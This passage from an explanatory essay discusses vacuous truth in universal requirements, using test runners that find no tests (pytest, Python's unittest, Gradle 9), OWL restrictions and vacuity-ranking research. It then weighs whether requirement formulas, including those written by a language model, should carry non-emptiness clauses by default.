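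AWS has kept the plain meaning of "all" in the operator and leaves authors to add the clause. OWL, a standard language for defining classes of things, also uses the plain meaning. An OWL author could define a "well-handled night" as one that has only acknowledged alarms. A night known to have had no alarms trivially satisfies this universal restriction. To exclude such nights, the author adds an existential restriction requiring at least one acknowledged alarm.

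Unlike a program that reads a log, OWL software does not infer that there were no alarms just because none appear in the data, since the data may be incomplete. It will not classify night C as well handled until somebody states that there were no alarms. This gives some protection against night D, when the log showed no alarms for the wrong reason, but not if someone assumes from the log that there were none and records that as a fact.

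### What test runners do when they find no tests

A test runner is a program that finds and runs a software project's automated tests. It returns an exit code to the program that started it, and by convention 0 means success. "All tests passed" is true if there are no tests, so a runner that follows the plain formula returns 0 when it finds none.

The widely used Python test runner pytest exits with code 0 if it collected tests and all of them passed, 1 if some failed, and 5 if it collected none (*Exit codes*). Code 5 means "not applicable" only to programs that distinguish the codes. Many programs treat every code except 0 as a failure, and for them 5 has the same effect as a non-emptiness clause.

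Python's built-in test runner, unittest, used to return 0 when it found no tests. In the forum thread *Unittest: Fail if zero tests were discovered*, someone who works on the Linux distribution Debian proposed changing this. Debian runs its packages' tests automatically. When a new version of a package moves its tests to another folder, the runner may no longer find them, and the package passes without any testing. Another participant described searching through old versions of Python for the change that had broken a test. The search tool counted versions that did not contain the test as successes, which misdirected the search.

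Python 3.12 introduced exit code 5 for runs without tests. Users soon complained that this also made test files fail when all their tests were skipped on purpose, for instance because they apply to another operating system. A participant in the *Unittest* thread objected that finding no tests is "fundamentally different" from finding some and skipping them all, since finding none suggests a faulty setup, while skipping them all is probably intentional.

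The developers agreed. The change record CPython's *unittest runner* explains that code 5 was meant to catch test suites the runner had not discovered, and that if the runner skipped some tests, it must have discovered them. In Python's documentation, code 5 now means that no tests were run or skipped. In effect, the developers had put the clause on the wrong class. They had required at least one test that ran, ∃t Run(t), when they wanted at least one test that the runner had found, ∃t Found(t). The manager makes the same kind of correction when she requires a working alarm unit instead of an alarm.

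The build tool Gradle added a similar rule in version 9. If a project contains test files and the user has not applied a filter, the test task fails when it discovers no tests. The rule is meant to catch projects whose tests are written for one framework while the task is set up for another. Users can turn it off.

The same release creates a case that such a rule does not catch. Earlier versions automatically gave the project's standard test files to any extra test tasks that users defined. Version 9 does not, so an extra task that relied on this has no test files and silently stops running tests. The new rule misses this because it has the form "if there are test files, there must be tests", which holds vacuously when there are no test files. In the forum post *Integration test task got no source after Gradle v9 upgrade*, a user reports that a project's integration tests, which check whether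 its parts work together, had stopped running after the upgrade.

### Should the clause be the default?

Engineers and anyone who instructs a language model to write formulas have to choose a default for cases they have not thought about. One proposal is to add a non-emptiness clause to every universal requirement unless someone decides against it. The alternative is to leave the clause out and check separately for empty classes.

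The best argument for adding clauses by default is that a clause added by mistake is easier to notice than a missing one. The mistaken clause makes the check fail and somebody complains, as the Python users did about skipped tests, whereas a check with a missing clause passes and nobody has a reason to look. Kulkarni (2024), in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure with python 3.12*, describes a test job in the Linux distribution Ubuntu that had run no tests for at least three releases, and possibly since someone first added it. The job counted as a success until Python 3.12 made it fail. A default clause would also suit readers like the Americans in the survey, who almost never called "every" sentences about empty classes true.

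Defenders of plain formulas can reply that a visible failure does not always lead to a repair. When Kulkarni tried to run the missing tests, many seemed to fail. Ubuntu's released fix commented out the job. That was a reasonable short-term decision, and it at least ended the false success, but the package still had no working tests in that job. If the clause had failed for no good reason, as on night C, people would have been even quicker to switch it off.

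They can also point to experience with vacuity detection. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* describes how engineers respond to a tool that reports too much. Its example is a traffic light with the requirement "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green". Many traffic lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. The part about the car makes no difference for these lights, so a vacuity check flags the requirement even though the light works correctly. The requirement isn't badly written either, if engineers use the same set of requirements for many kinds of traffic lights.

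Ben-David and Kupferman warn that if many results are like this, users may ignore all of them and miss real problems. Designers complained so often that some tools now report only certain kinds of vacuity. The evidence for this is a personal communication about experience at IBM's Haifa laboratory, and the paper has no figures on how many warnings users ignored or how many of those mattered.

Supporters of the clause can answer that this evidence mostly concerns a different kind of warning. The traffic light is flagged because its response comes whether or not a car does, not because cars never come. Ben-David and Kupferman propose a ranking of the results that puts a missing trigger at the top. They imagine a random run in which each basic statement, such as "a car approaches", is true at each moment with probability 1/2. The less likely such a run is to satisfy the stricter formula that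 the vacuity check found to hold, the more seriously the engineer should take the result.

- "No car ever approaches" has probability 0, because over an endless run a car is certain to come at some point. This result gets the highest rank.
- "The light turns green again and again" has probability 1, so this result gets the lowest rank.

The time limit in the alarm requirement complicates the calculation. "No alarm ever goes off" has probability 0, but so does "at every moment, an acknowledgement arrives within the next 60 seconds", because an endless random run will eventually contain 60 seconds without one. For such cases, Ben-David and Kupferman drop "at every moment" and compare the probabilities at a single moment. If the run advances in steps of one second, "no alarm now" has probability 1/2, while "an acknowledgement arrives within the next 60 seconds" has probability 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which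 is almost 1. The missing alarm again gets the higher rank. Calculating exact probabilities can take a lot of computation, so they also give a quick estimate based on the structure of the formula.

However, the ranking does not take into account which classes ought to be empty. Suppose the door of the robot cage stays locked whenever the robot is running, so nobody can enter during operation. "Nobody ever enters" also has probability 0, so the emergency-stop requirement goes to the top of the list together with the disconnected alarm unit. The emergency-stop result confirms that the lock works, while the alarm result reveals a serious fault. Engineers would need the questions about control and purpose to tell them apart.

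A check on the design warns once if the design can never raise an alarm, but a non-emptiness clause on the morning form warns after every quiet night. So although a missing trigger ranks high as a problem in a design, that is no reason to fail a single night without one. The clause also affects which inferences are valid. For example, a statement about all alarms no longer implies the same statement about all fire alarms, because there may have been no fire alarms.

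But a separate check works only if someone runs it and reads the result. According to a forum reply, the Gradle user's setup had been producing a warning since version 8.1, yet the tests still disappeared. A failed build would have been harder to overlook. Separate checks can also test the wrong thing. For the dialysis machine's 39 conditional requirements, the solver compared the triggers only with background facts.

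On balance, the clause should not be the default for every universal statement, because so many of them are rules about events that nobody wants. It is a good default for two narrower groups. The first is reports of evidence, such as test results, where an empty class means that there is no evidence. A participant in the *Unittest* thread remarked that people who expect to find no tests would have a hard time justifying the use of a test runner. The second is conditions that release something when they are true, such as a payment or access to a server. In both groups, a false pass usually does more harm than a false failure.

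For everything else, the engineer can keep the plain formula and print the number of members beside the verdict. The form would show "pass, 3 of 3" for night A, "fail, 2 of 3" for night B and "pass, 0 of 0" for night C. This adds no failures, and the day supervisor will not assume there were alarms. Night D would also show "0 of 0", so the form needs a second line for the alarm unit.

A language model that formalizes requirements could do something similar by writing ∃a Alarm(a) on a separate line, marked as a possible assumption that the sentence does not state. The engineer could then accept it, delete it or replace it with a condition about the alarm unit. For the dialysis machine, that would mean 39 extra lines, and some would say that a dangerous condition occurs, such as a venous pressure below its limit, which nobody would want to require. The model would have to leave out classes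 that are obviously better empty to keep the list short enough to read, and it could get some of those wrong.
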